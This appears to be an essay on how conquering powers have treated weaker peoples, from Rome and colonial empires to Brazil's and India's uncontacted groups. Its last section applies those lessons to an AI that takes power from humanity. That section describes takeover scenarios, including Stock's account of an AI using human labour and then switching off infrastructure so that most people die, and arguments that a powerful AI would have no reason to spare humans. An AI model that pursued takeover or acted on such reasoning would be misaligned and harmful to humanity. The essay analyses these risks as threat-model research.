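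If these estimates are right, at least two thirds of free provincials were still not Roman citizens after two centuries of imperial rule. Rome annexed Macedonia in 146 BCE, so a Macedonian family could have waited more than 350 years for citizenship.

### Claudius and the Gauls

In 48 CE leading men from the parts of Gaul that Caesar had conquered, who were already Roman citizens, asked for the right to hold office in Rome, which would let them enter the Senate. Scholars disagree about whether a law or only snobbery had kept them out. Many senators objected, but the emperor Claudius spoke for the Gauls. His speech survives in two versions, one on a bronze tablet from Lyon and the other in the *Annals* of Tacitus, who wrote some seventy years later. Roux, in *Tacitus Annals XI.23-24*, explains that Tacitus condensed and rearranged the speech and gave more space to citizenship, but kept the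 main message.

In the tablet's version of *Speech to the Senate*, Claudius asks the senators not to recoil from his proposal as a "revolutionary innovation", because Rome had changed its constitution many times. In Tacitus's version, he also says that Sparta and Athens were ruined because they "spurned from them as aliens those whom they had conquered". This is a reasonable diagnosis for Sparta, which kept the helots in servitude while its own citizens fell from about 8,000 in 480 BCE to perhaps 1,000 in Aristotle's time.

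Claudius also answered the complaint that Gauls had once sacked Rome. He said that the Etruscans had taken Roman hostages and the Samnites had humiliated a Roman army, yet their descendants were now Romans. He praised the Gauls for a century of loyal peace, though Roux notes that he left out a Gallic revolt in 21 CE. In Tacitus's version, he adds that Rome would do better to have the Gauls' wealth on its side than to keep it separate. The Aedui became the first Gallic people with the right to enter the Senate, according to *Tacitus Annals XI.25.1*. They had been Roman allies before Caesar's invasion.

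Other Gallic peoples had no one left to send to the Senate. *Caesar in Gaul* (Roymans and Fernández-Götz) finds destruction, mass enslavement, deportation and "probably even genocide" in northern Gaul. The Eburones, whose name Caesar had wanted to wipe out, disappeared as a people. *The Dark Side of the Empire* (Fernández-Götz, Maschek and Roymans) calls the Roman system of this period a predatory political economy and objects to accounts of Roman expansion that leave out the predation. The senators Claudius admitted were descended from the survivors, mostly from the richest.

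Peoples who survived Roman conquest also lost much. Caesar and Augustus settled between half a million and a million Italians in the provinces, often on confiscated land. The Gauls lost their independence at once and their language over the next few centuries. Still, provincials who became Roman usually kept their children, property and most of their gods, and the ambitious could benefit.

In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly every free person in the Roman Empire. *Fifty Years before the Antonine Constitution* (Besson, 2017) reports that new citizens took his family name, Aurelius, which spread quickly. The historian Cassius Dio, who loathed Caracalla, wrote that the emperor did it to collect more tax, since only citizens paid inheritance duties. By then Roman courts increasingly punished people according to rank, and a poor farmer gained much less from citizenship than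 the Gallic nobles had in 48 CE.

Rome had a practical reason to absorb defeated peoples, because it was nearly always at war and needed more soldiers and officials than its own population could supply. This need would have been smaller if Rome had no enemies left.

### Foreign backers and national minorities

Rome mostly let its subjects keep their own customs, whereas modern governments have often wanted a whole population to share one national culture. In *The Politics of Nation-Building*, the political scientist Harris Mylonas asks when such governments absorb, tolerate or get rid of a minority. He starts with the Armenians, whom Ottoman officials once called their "most loyal" religious community and whom a later Ottoman government destroyed. By then, the empire's rulers had come to suspect the Armenians of working for foreign powers. Cultural differences between Armenians and Turks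 can't explain the change in treatment, because they had existed all along.

His theory uses two facts about a minority's situation: whether a foreign power supports it, and whether the government it lives under wants to change the country's borders or keep them.

| The minority's foreign backer | Government content with its borders | Government that wants to change them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Assimilation | Assimilation |
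| An ally of the government | Accommodation | Accommodation |
| An enemy of the government | Intense assimilation, including sending settlers into the minority's region | Exclusion |

Assimilation here means what other scholars call absorption. Accommodation lets the minority keep its own schools, religion or language, and exclusion covers deportation and mass killing. A minority is worst off when an enemy state supports it and its own government wants more territory, because that government expects conflict and assumes the minority will help the enemy. A government content with its borders has more time to change the minority's loyalties.

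Mylonas tested this theory on the Balkan states after the First World War, which had similar economies and a shared Ottoman past but treated their minorities very differently. In *Cross-National Variation* (2013), he finds strong support for it. Neither a minority's size nor having a national homeland elsewhere made a significant difference. Christian states were no more likely to exclude Muslims, their former rulers, once he took foreign backing into account. States were more likely to leave groups with a different language and religion as they were than to assimilate them, but these differences didn't predict which groups a state would expel.

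The theory got 19 percent of the Balkan cases wrong, according to *The Politics of Nation-Building*, a review by Kendrick Kuo in E-IR. Its 81 percent accuracy is well above the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three policies. Always guessing the most common policy would also beat 33 percent, and is a fairer comparison.

Some of the errors matter a lot. In *Odd Cases*, Mylonas (2013) lists Romania, which accommodated its Hungarians although an enemy backed them, and Greece, which accommodated Muslims in its north but required them to move to Turkey after 1923. He suggests that some policies were only temporary and that the choice of dates can change a case's classification. Both points are sensible, but he made them after seeing the results, so they need testing on other cases.

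Serbian policy towards Albanians changed repeatedly, so fixed cultural differences between the two peoples can't explain the changes. Kuo summarises the sequence as exclusion from 1878 to 1915, assimilation from 1918 to 1923, accommodation around 1924, and assimilation again until 1941. Kuo also notes that the theory doesn't cover cases in which an ally and an enemy support the same minority.

Governments that kill may fear foreign pressure, as the statistics on trade and genocide hint. Mylonas's findings suggest that foreign support can also put a minority at greater risk if it comes from a rival of the minority's own government. In his theory, a minority without foreign support is less likely to be expelled, but its government is likely to try to assimilate it.

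### Taking the children

By the 1880s no foreign power supported the native peoples of the United States or Canada, and both governments set out to assimilate them. In 1879 the army officer Richard Henry Pratt opened the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania, far from its pupils' families. Staff cut the children's hair, gave them new names and punished them for speaking their own languages. Pratt said in 1892 that the aim was to "kill the Indian" in a person and "save the man".

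Canada ran a similar system of residential schools with the churches, and about 150,000 children attended them. Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge of Indian affairs, told a parliamentary committee in 1920 that he wanted to continue until every Indian in Canada had "been absorbed into the body politic" and there was no Indian department and no "Indian question". Wolfe counts this kind of assimilation as elimination.

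Official inquiries have reached increasingly severe conclusions about these policies.

- Australia's Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission estimated in *Bringing Them Home* (1997) that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were taken from their families between about 1910 and 1970. It concluded that the policy met the UN definition of genocide, which covers the forced transfer of children.
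- Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the residential schools part of a "cultural genocide" in 2015.
- The US Department of the Interior reported in 2024 that the federal government had operated or supported 417 Indian boarding schools, and confirmed the deaths of at least 973 children at them.
- In 2025 the Yoorrook Justice Commission in the Australian state of Victoria found that colonisation there had been a genocide. Its evidence included massacres and disease as well as child removal. Three of its five commissioners did not approve the inclusion of the key findings.

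Most of the children sent to Canada's residential schools survived, but the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation has recorded more than 4,100 deaths, nearly 3 percent of the 150,000 pupils, and its records are incomplete. The early schools were much deadlier. Peter Bryce, the Indian department's chief medical officer, reported in 1907 that 24 percent of the pupils who had attended fifteen prairie schools were dead, mostly from tuberculosis. Absorption was meant to spare lives, but officials who valued the children only as future members of another society spent little on their health.

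Citizenship could also be part of a policy of forced assimilation. In 1924, the United States made all Native Americans born in the country citizens, but some Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) leaders rejected citizenship because they already belonged to their own nation. By contrast, the Gallic nobles of 48 CE had asked to become Roman senators, and their sons had not been taken away to be assimilated.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

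In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, proposed to strip the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, of its factories and mines, give some German territory to neighbouring countries and split the rest into two states. President Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, initialled a statement that aimed to make Germany a country "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected that Europe needed the Ruhr's coal and steel, and that forced poverty would be a crime and would lead to another war. Roosevelt backed away from the plan within weeks, after newspapers reported it.

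The orders that American commanders received in 1945 retained some of Morgenthau's severity. Commanders were to do nothing to rebuild Germany's economy beyond what would prevent disease and unrest. Former president Herbert Hoover inspected the results in early 1947 and warned that nobody could turn Germany into a pastoral state without exterminating or removing 25 million people. Morgenthau had not proposed killing anyone, but Germany paid for imported food by exporting manufactured goods and could not feed everyone without its factories.

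New orders in July 1947 described a productive Germany as necessary to Europe's prosperity. Between 1948 and 1952 West Germany received about $1.4 billion of the roughly $13 billion that the United States spent on the Marshall Plan, its programme for rebuilding Europe. Britain received more than twice as much. In 1953 West Germany's creditors cut its foreign debts by about half, and in 1955 it joined NATO, ten years after Germany's surrender.

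Americans had been even more hostile to the Japanese. In a Gallup poll of December 1944, 13 percent of respondents wanted to kill them all. The occupation that began the next year prosecuted Japan's wartime leaders, wrote a new constitution, gave women the vote, and had the Japanese government buy land from landlords and sell it cheaply to tenants. But it took little responsibility for the economy until about 1948, when American officials dropped most plans for reparations and began to promote industrial recovery. In all, the United States gave Japan about $2 billion in aid. It also kept bases in Japan after 1952 and governed Okinawa until 1972.

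Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains the timing of American generosity toward Germany and Japan rather well. The largest efforts at economic recovery in both countries came after American officials had decided they needed allies against communism. The Korean War, which began in 1950, strengthened the case for rearming Germany and ending the occupation of Japan.

Cold War rivalry only partly explains how the Western powers treated Germany and Japan. Stimson argued against Morgenthau while the Soviet Union was still an ally, and Japanese women voted in April 1946, well before the occupation's priorities changed. Britain also had a financial motive. It was spending about £80 million a year on its zone of Germany while rationing bread at home, and a Germany that could export would pay for its own food. Without the Cold War, the Western powers would probably still have let Germany recover, but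 more slowly and with less money.

The Americans and British, who did not want German farmland, helped restore Germany in the west. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the land on which millions of Germans lived, and at Potsdam in 1945 the Allies agreed to the transfer of Germans from both countries and Hungary. About 12 million Germans fled or were driven out of eastern Europe, and at least several hundred thousand died.

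### Self-government for the Transvaal

Britain had restored a defeated enemy forty years earlier, without a Cold War motive. The Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers of the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, surrendered in 1902 after a guerrilla war in which thousands of their family members died in British camps. The peace treaty gave them £3 million for rebuilding and promised eventual self-government. It also postponed any decision on votes for Africans until after self-government, which in practice left that decision to the settlers.

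A new Liberal government in London granted the Transvaal self-government in December 1906. White men could vote, but Africans, who were about 74 percent of the population in the 1904 census, could not. Louis Botha, who had commanded the Boer army, became prime minister the following year.

Britain benefited from making allies of the defeated Boers. When war with Germany broke out in 1914, Botha, the prime minister of a united South Africa, suppressed a rebellion by other Boers and conquered German South West Africa for Britain. His government had also passed the Natives Land Act of 1913, which barred Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7 percent of the country.

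At least 14,000 Africans had also died in British camps during the war, and many Africans had worked for the British army. Britain still gave them less after the war than it gave the Boers, who had fought against it. In Natal, a neighbouring British colony, troops killed more than 3,000 Zulus in 1906 while putting down a revolt against a poll tax. The Boers were better armed and harder to govern by force, so Britain had more to gain from a bargain with them, but British politicians also regarded them as fellow white people who were fit to rule. Both reasons favoured a bargain with the Boers, so this case doesn't show which mattered more.

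### Do lenient terms last?

Statistical research offers much less support than Botha's loyalty does for the idea that generous terms make a lasting peace. Most of it concerns civil wars and compares negotiated settlements with outright victories. Duck of Minerva's *Peace Settlements May Do More Harm Than Good* (2010) reports that Monica Duffy Toft studied 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007 and found that those ending in a settlement were twice as likely to start again. DFID's *Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, a study for Britain's development ministry, also found that peace lasted longer after military victories, especially government victories, but that most of the factors it tested explained little.

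Wars that end in agreements cannot be fairly compared with wars that end in victory. The German development institute IDOS (2015) points out that those ending in agreements had lasted eight times as long on average. Negotiated settlements mostly follow wars that neither side could win, which have caused more destruction and left two armies still in the field. Some of those wars would probably have resumed whatever the terms of the agreement.

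The Kroc Institute's *New Book Examines Conditions for Lasting Peace* reports that Peter Wallensteen, a peace researcher, judged peace by whether people had dignity, physical safety and confidence that the arrangement would last, not just by the absence of fighting. By that measure, he found that settlements since the Cold War did better than victories. A victor can prevent a new war by crushing the losers, which would count as a success if peace were measured only by whether war resumed.

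None of these studies tests leniency directly, because a victor can be harsh or kind. The Boers, the Germans and the Japanese all lost outright and later received favourable terms. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter found in *Ensuring Peace* (2008) that peace after wars between states lasted longer when the winner had replaced the loser's government, which is not a lenient policy.

The long peace that followed Germany's defeat in 1945 can't be credited to generosity alone. In 1919 the victors demanded reparations but left Germany with its own government and most of its territory, and it was at war with them again twenty years later. In 1945 they abolished its government, took about a quarter of its prewar territory and stationed troops in the rest. The Western powers then helped their part of the country to recover, but they also kept troops there for decades.

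## Protecting peoples who could neither threaten nor pay

The Boers, the Germans and the Japanese all had something to offer the powers that restored them. Other peoples had no useful army or trade to offer, yet some members of a stronger society still spent money, used their influence or lost lives protecting them. Such cases are rare, and in most of them the protectors gained something too.

### Spain and the New Laws

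Bartolomé de las Casas came to Hispaniola in 1502 as a settler. He later held an encomienda, a royal grant of labour and tribute from a group of native people. He gave it up in 1514 and spent the next half-century, mostly as a Dominican friar, lobbying the Spanish court against his fellow colonists. Early on he proposed replacing native workers with enslaved Africans, a proposal he came to regret.

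In November 1542 Emperor Charles V signed the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Indians, prohibited new encomiendas and returned existing ones to the crown when their holders died. Peru's encomienda holders rebelled and killed the region's first viceroy. In New Spain, according to *New Laws of 1542*, the viceroy Antonio de Mendoza avoided a rebellion by not enforcing the disputed clauses. Charles gave way in 1545 and let holders pass on their grants for another generation. A royal envoy defeated the Peruvian rebels in 1548, but the concession stood. The ban on slavery held up better, and in Guatemala a new chief judge, Alonso López de Cerrato, began freeing Indian slaves in 1548, which infuriated the settlers.

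The crown had its own reasons for the reform. *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* describes a conflict between "feudalists", who wanted encomiendas to reproduce Old World society, and "regalists", who wanted to keep power in the king's hands. *Why were the New Laws of 1542 decreed?* (Masters 2022) argues that the reforms began when royal ministers grew alarmed that rival factions of Peruvian conquistadors were infiltrating the council that governed the Indies. In Masters's account, Las Casas had most of his influence later, at a meeting in Valladolid in the summer of 1542.

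The native peoples of Peru could also pay. They owed tribute to the crown, which lost that income when settlers worked them to death. In the 1550s the encomienda holders offered the king millions to make their grants permanent. In 1560 Las Casas and another friar made a counter-offer on behalf of Peru's native lords, promising 100,000 ducats more than whatever the Spaniards bid.

In 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests until a panel of theologians and jurists had considered whether they were just, a decision that is harder to explain by self-interest. The panel met at Valladolid and heard Las Casas and the humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda. Sepúlveda argued that Indians were barbarians naturally suited to obey, that idolatry and human sacrifice deserved punishment, and that war would rescue the victims of sacrifice and open the way for missionaries. Las Casas replied that peoples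 with cities and laws were not barbarians in Aristotle's sense, and that Christians had no authority to punish unbelievers who had never accepted their faith. He also argued that a war to rescue the victims of sacrifice would kill more innocent people than it saved, and that nobody could be converted by terror.

The judges never issued a joint verdict. Sepúlveda failed to get permission to print his book in Spain, but the conquests resumed within a few years. In 1573 Philip II's new rules replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification".

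### Distant governments and settlers

Later empires had the same trouble with their colonists. Settlers got the land they took, while the government in Europe might have to pay for troops if the owners fought back. In 1763, with an Indian war under way, Britain banned its American colonists from settling west of the Appalachians, but it had too few soldiers to keep them out. George Washington, who wanted land there, told his agent in 1767 that the ban was a "temporary expedient".

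Governments overseas also relied on settlers to carry out the law. In June 1838 stockmen murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek in New South Wales. The colony put eleven men on trial, and a jury of colonists acquitted them all. The attorney general tried seven of them again for a different victim's murder, and a second jury convicted them. Their hanging outraged many settlers. Colonial courts very rarely punished such killings, and many historians think these executions mainly made later killers more secretive.

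Settlers could also wait until they governed themselves to get protections removed. When Britain gave Western Australia self-government in 1890, it kept control of Aboriginal affairs and required the colony to spend £5,000 a year on Aboriginal welfare, or 1 percent of its revenue once that passed £500,000. A gold rush then multiplied the colony's revenue, which raised the amount it had to spend. Colonial politicians resented the requirement, and in 1897 London let them repeal it.

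Advocates for native peoples might win an argument in a capital where few people stood to gain from taking native land, as they did in London in the 1830s. But a distant government was not always milder than its officials in the colony. In South West Africa, the governor wanted to negotiate with the Herero, but Berlin sent General Lothar von Trotha, who tried to exterminate them.

### Britain's 1837 committee

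Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the parliamentary campaign against slavery, turned next to the native peoples of the colonies. He chaired a House of Commons committee that took evidence from 1835 and reported in 1837. Its first suggestion, according to Towards Truth's *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes (British Settlements)*, was that the executive should be responsible for protecting native inhabitants. The committee did not trust colonial legislatures with this because they represented settlers, who were parties to the disputes.

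The inquiry had one large effect before it finished. In 1835 the governor of the Cape had annexed a wide strip of Xhosa land after a frontier war. The colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, ordered him to give it back, partly because of what witnesses had told Buxton and his allies. Returning the land also saved Britain the expense of holding it. Britain took the land again in 1847, after another war.

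In Australia and New Zealand, the 1837 Select Committee report led to the appointment of protectors, officials who were supposed to defend Aboriginal people and Māori. The Quaker missionary James Backhouse posted copies to colonists he hoped to influence. He told one of them that the government was "awaking to a sense of its error", according to *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines* (2019). The government chose George Augustus Robinson as Chief Protector in the Port Phillip district, now Victoria. He had just removed the last Aboriginal Tasmanians to the islands where most of them died.

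Robinson had four assistants but no power to stop the sheep farmers who were occupying the district. Towards Truth's *Protectors and Aboriginal people* reports that the assistants' duties included educating children "as early and extensively as it may be practicable", as part of a plan to civilise Aboriginal people. New South Wales reviewed the protectorate in 1849 and then closed it. Adhikari writes that sheep farming destroyed the Aboriginal societies of Victoria in fifteen years, and the protectorate operated for ten of them.

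The committee's supporters founded the Aborigines Protection Society in 1837 to campaign on its findings. *The British and Foreign Aborigines Protection Society*, a notice in The Spectator that December, judged that the society's labours had "not been very influential". The society lasted into the twentieth century and publicised many abuses, but it never had anything like the anti-slavery movement's mass support. Britain had little self-interest in the protectorates and put little effort into them.

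### The campaign against the slave trade

Britain put far more into suppressing the Atlantic slave trade. It had been the leading slave trader, and its ships carried 52 percent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807. Over the next sixty years, Britain bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them stop as well.

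Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly sailors and soldiers who caught diseases in West Africa, and that it cost 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
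|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost business in captives and in goods sold to slavers | 0.55 |
| Fewer sales of British goods in West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fewer sales of British goods in the West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95, which exceeds Kaufmann and Pape's total by exactly the figure for West African exports. They may have left that line out because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders.

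A more serious problem is that the table counts lost gains from slavery as a cost. More than a quarter of the total is business that Britain lost by no longer trading in slaves, and much of the rest is lost trade with colonies that could no longer import them. The headline figure therefore mainly measures how much Britain had been gaining from slavery, and it is odd to count giving up such gains as generosity. Actively suppressing the trade cost 0.05 percent of national income. Kaufmann and Pape report that between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave 0.23 percent in untied development aid, meaning aid that recipients needn't spend in the donor country. The lost profits still matter politically, since the Britons who had been making that money had to be outvoted or persuaded.

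The campaign achieved little for decades. Slavers switched to other flags and shipped an average of 525,000 captives per decade between 1811 and 1850. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, after which Brazil enforced its own ban. Cuba followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

Kaufmann and Pape looked for hidden advantages to Britain in suppressing the slave trade and found few. The naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the sea routes that mattered to Britain, and the patrols caused quarrels with France and the United States. The historian Eric Williams argued that abolition suited British capitalism because the sugar islands were already in decline, but Kaufmann and Pape regard this thesis as discredited. British sugar output reached a record just before abolition. They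 acknowledge that the navy would have attacked most foreign slave ships until 1814 anyway, because Britain was at war with the ships' governments.

Their own explanation is religion combined with close elections. Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, formed the core of the movement. They resented the privileges of the established Church and saw slavery and their rule by aristocrats and bishops as parts of the same corruption. Many believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery. Before 1807 the movement had only about thirty firm supporters in the House of Commons. The Tories, who had refused most other reforms, could concede abolition to look responsive without giving up power at home.

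After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up roughly 21 percent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the main parties were between 4 and 16 percent apart, so neither could risk losing the Dissenters' support. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists disagreed about everything else and had nothing to trade, so a party that wanted their support had to accept their cause in full.

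Other research gives more weight to politicians' own convictions. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. Both explanations can be true, because voters who cared about slavery would tend to elect members who did too.

Fear of divine punishment was a kind of self-interest, since a Dissenter who expected God to ruin England over slavery thought abolition would make the country safer. But only someone who already considered slavery a terrible sin could have this fear. Such fear is a fragile protection for people with no power, because it depends entirely on what their protectors believe about themselves and their God.

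Not all the enslaved were powerless. In late 1831 tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica, and Buxton told Parliament that without emancipation there would be civil war in the colonies. When Parliament acted in 1833, it voted £20 million to the owners and nothing to the slaves, who had to keep working as "apprentices" until 1838. The captives on Brazilian and Cuban ships were closer to helpless, since they could do nothing to Britain and had nothing to give it. Even so, Britain sent more than 30,000 of the people its navy freed to the West Indies as indentured workers.

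*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises later writers for mythologising Britain's campaign against the slave trade, and recommends that liberals use force sparingly. Britain also used the campaign to expand, annexing Lagos in 1861 partly on the grounds of ending the slave trade there. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how abolitionism became a guiding norm for "civilisational" action. Three centuries earlier, Sepúlveda had defended conquest as a way to rescue the people being conquered.

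The British public's willingness to pay also had a limit. Taxes that favoured sugar from British colonies cost consumers at least an extra £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846, or about four shillings a head. In 1841 a government fell after proposing to end this preference. Parliament ended it in 1846, after which imports of slave-grown sugar rose sharply and shipments of captives to Brazil and Cuba increased.

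### Peoples who avoid contact

The peoples who still refuse contact with the states around them are the closest match to a tiny population wholly at another's mercy. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. The organisation believes that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years, but it campaigns for these peoples, so its forecasts deserve some caution. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of the groups, and mining more than 40 percent.

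Outsiders can unintentionally kill uncontacted peoples by bringing disease. Survival International reports that more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon typically die this way. Brazil's government nevertheless sought contact for decades, because it wanted to open up the forest and many officials thought contact was inevitable. So many people died that in 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a policy of no contact. Its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, now looks for signs of a group, such as abandoned camps, without approaching it. It can then issue a temporary order closing the land to outsiders, and later mark out a permanent territory. The people inside remain free to make contact.

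Permanent protection is slow to arrive. In 1999, FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, confirmed that the Kawahiva, who may number only a few dozen, lived in Mato Grosso. A judge lobbied by loggers overturned the Kawahiva's temporary protection in 2005, but campaigners got it reinstated. FUNAI staff marked the boundary in June and July 2026, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). They cut a path around the 411,000-hectare territory and put up about 140 signs. In the last known invasion, in 2023, a farmer cleared four or five hectares.

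A marked boundary doesn't guarantee that the people inside it have enough to eat. On 16 November 2026 about 20 isolated Awá approached a village of the Guajajara, an Indigenous people who share their territory in north-eastern Brazil. Some of the children and older people looked very thin. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that the Awá asked for yams, were given food by the Guajajara and soon went back into the forest. FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, activated a contingency plan. Nobody knows why the Awá came. Some of their protectors are Guajajara volunteers, who are far from dominant themselves and have patrolled the forest against loggers for years.

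India protects about 150 Sentinelese on North Sentinel Island. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders from the island, and the exclusion zone extends five kilometres out to sea. Officials used to visit with coconuts and other gifts, but they stopped trying to make contact after the islanders repeatedly rejected them and campaigners protested. Survival International describes the current policy as "eyes on, hands off". The islanders killed two poachers in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. The Indian authorities gave up trying to recover Chau's body and did not retaliate.

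Enforcement against visitors is weaker than the law suggests. In March 2025 an American YouTuber, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed for about five minutes and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut. He faced up to five years in prison, but IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* reports that he paid a fine of 15,000 rupees ($161) and published his video in May 2026. Fishing boats are probably a bigger danger. The researcher Manish Chandi says in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that trawlers and poachers often enter the islands' coastal buffer zones and take the turtles, lobsters and sharks that the inhabitants eat.

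The same 1956 regulation covers the Shompen, a few hundred mostly uncontacted people on the island of Great Nicobar. But the island is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers* (Khandekar and Nair, 2026) reports that the Indian government is spending $9 billion on a port, an airport and a city there. The government's own 2015 policy on the Shompen had warned against a major port. Thirty-nine genocide scholars wrote to the government in 2024, saying the project would amount to genocide. The government maintains that it will not displace the Shompen.

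India's treatment of the Sentinelese and the Shompen is close to a natural experiment. Under the same regulation, the government leaves the Sentinelese alone but builds a $9 billion project over land that the Shompen use. The Sentinelese shoot arrows at intruders, which the Shompen seldom do, but arrows would be very unlikely to stop a project of that size. A much bigger difference is that the Indian state has no important use for North Sentinel.

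Brazil and India benefit somewhat from their restraint. Both avoid the embarrassment of letting a people die out, and the reserves preserve forest. Chandi says the islands' tribal reserves have richer wildlife than their official parks. But these benefits are small and mostly go to people other than the officials who patrol the boundaries, so the two countries' restraint is still some of the best evidence that states will protect people who can neither threaten nor pay them.

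### What made protection possible

Protection cost each protector least when a large population shared the expense. The Kawahiva's territory comes to about 19 square metres for each Brazilian. If the land were worth $1,000 a hectare, an illustrative price, giving it up would cost each Brazilian less than $2. If 500 ranchers divided it instead, each would gain $822,000. Hardly any Brazilian would notice the loss, but each rancher would have a strong reason to hire a lawyer, fund a politician or start clearing trees.

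Advocates therefore had to be organised and persistent. Las Casas lobbied for fifty years, the abolitionists collected almost 1.5 million signatures in 1833, and the Kawahiva's supporters needed 27 years to secure a boundary after FUNAI confirmed the group's existence. The protectors of Port Phillip had sympathisers in London but no comparable movement supporting them, and the colony closed their office after a decade.

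Advocates also needed a state that could restrain the people who would profit. Charles V signed the New Laws but couldn't make Peru obey them. Parliament could stop British slave ships in 1807 because they sailed from its own ports, but it needed another sixty years and the world's strongest navy to stop everyone else's. On Great Nicobar the Shompen have advocates, and India could easily keep developers out, but the state is itself the developer.

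## Which of these conditions would hold for a far stronger AI

Much like the Indian government on Great Nicobar, an AI that had taken power from humanity would have no higher authority to restrain it. Its treatment of people would depend on the same conditions as a human conqueror's, but some could be far less favourable.

Kokotajlo treats the conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover but expects the aftermath to differ. He points out that when human groups conquered one another, the losers often survived in servitude or on handouts from sympathetic priests, because the winners judged it profitable to keep them. He expects that an AI would not stay near the human level for long, so people would soon have no economic value to it. He also expects its values to differ from human values more than any two human groups' values differ from each other, which makes sympathy less likely.

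Which conditions would hold depends largely on how strong the AI is. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) distinguishes moderate-power systems, which are roughly human-level and would take a real risk by fighting humanity, from high-power systems, which could reliably defeat it. The table gives a plausible answer for each.

| Condition | Moderate-power AI | High-power AI |
|---|---|---|
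| Value of human labour | High, while people build and run its hardware | Close to nothing once machines do the work more cheaply |
| Demand for land and resources | Limited by how fast it can build | Could extend to the whole Earth and the Sun's output |
| Threat from humans | Serious, since people might switch it off | Small, apart from the chance that they build a rival AI |
| Membership | Depends on what training put into it | Depends on what training put into it |
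| Cost of sparing people | Possibly high, if it makes a takeover harder | A tiny share of its resources |
| Outside restraint | Governments, companies and other AIs | Other AIs, if any are strong enough and care |

### Human labour

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks a superintelligent AI would want to keep people as servants. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), an extract from his latest book, he observes that humans already work to build data centres, power plants and chips for AI, and that they are "pretty cheap too". Stock doesn't expect an AI to exterminate humanity, but he describes how it could. The AI would work with people for a century, until robots could do everything that humans do, and then switch itself off. Without power, water or transport, 95 percent of people would be dead within months. In this scenario, people help build the robots that replace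 them, so their usefulness only delays the danger.

The law of comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to think that a much more capable party still gains from trade. Both sides gain when the weaker one does the work at which it is least far behind. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). One country needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while its neighbour needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, they work 26 and 50 hours respectively. If the more productive country trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, they work 25 and 45. Salib and Goldstein rely on this law when they argue that people may remain valuable to AIs long after AIs surpass them at everything.

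But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the weaker side enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If an AI could do a person's work with 20 watts, and could run as many copies of itself as it had power for, it would pay the person at most 20 watts' worth of food, and the person would starve. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a stronger party has no need to trade with people if it can force them to work or take what they own. Sparta forced the helots to work, and settlers took what the Yuki owned.

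This is the limiting case of the labour model, in which a dominant group that cares only about income gains by killing people who can neither revolt nor cover their upkeep, if killing them costs little enough. In the model, patience leads rulers to spare useful workers, but it gives them more reason to kill useless ones because they value future savings more. Saving 1 per period from the next period onwards is worth 9 now at a discount factor of 0.9, and 99 at a discount factor of 0.99.

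### States that no longer need their citizens

People could lose their economic value without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service. Even a totalitarian government needs human police, who can refuse an order or let the government fall. If AI does this work, a government can neglect or mistreat its people and still collect revenue and keep order. Competition would make the change hard to resist, since a state that insisted on human officials and soldiers could fall behind states that used AI.

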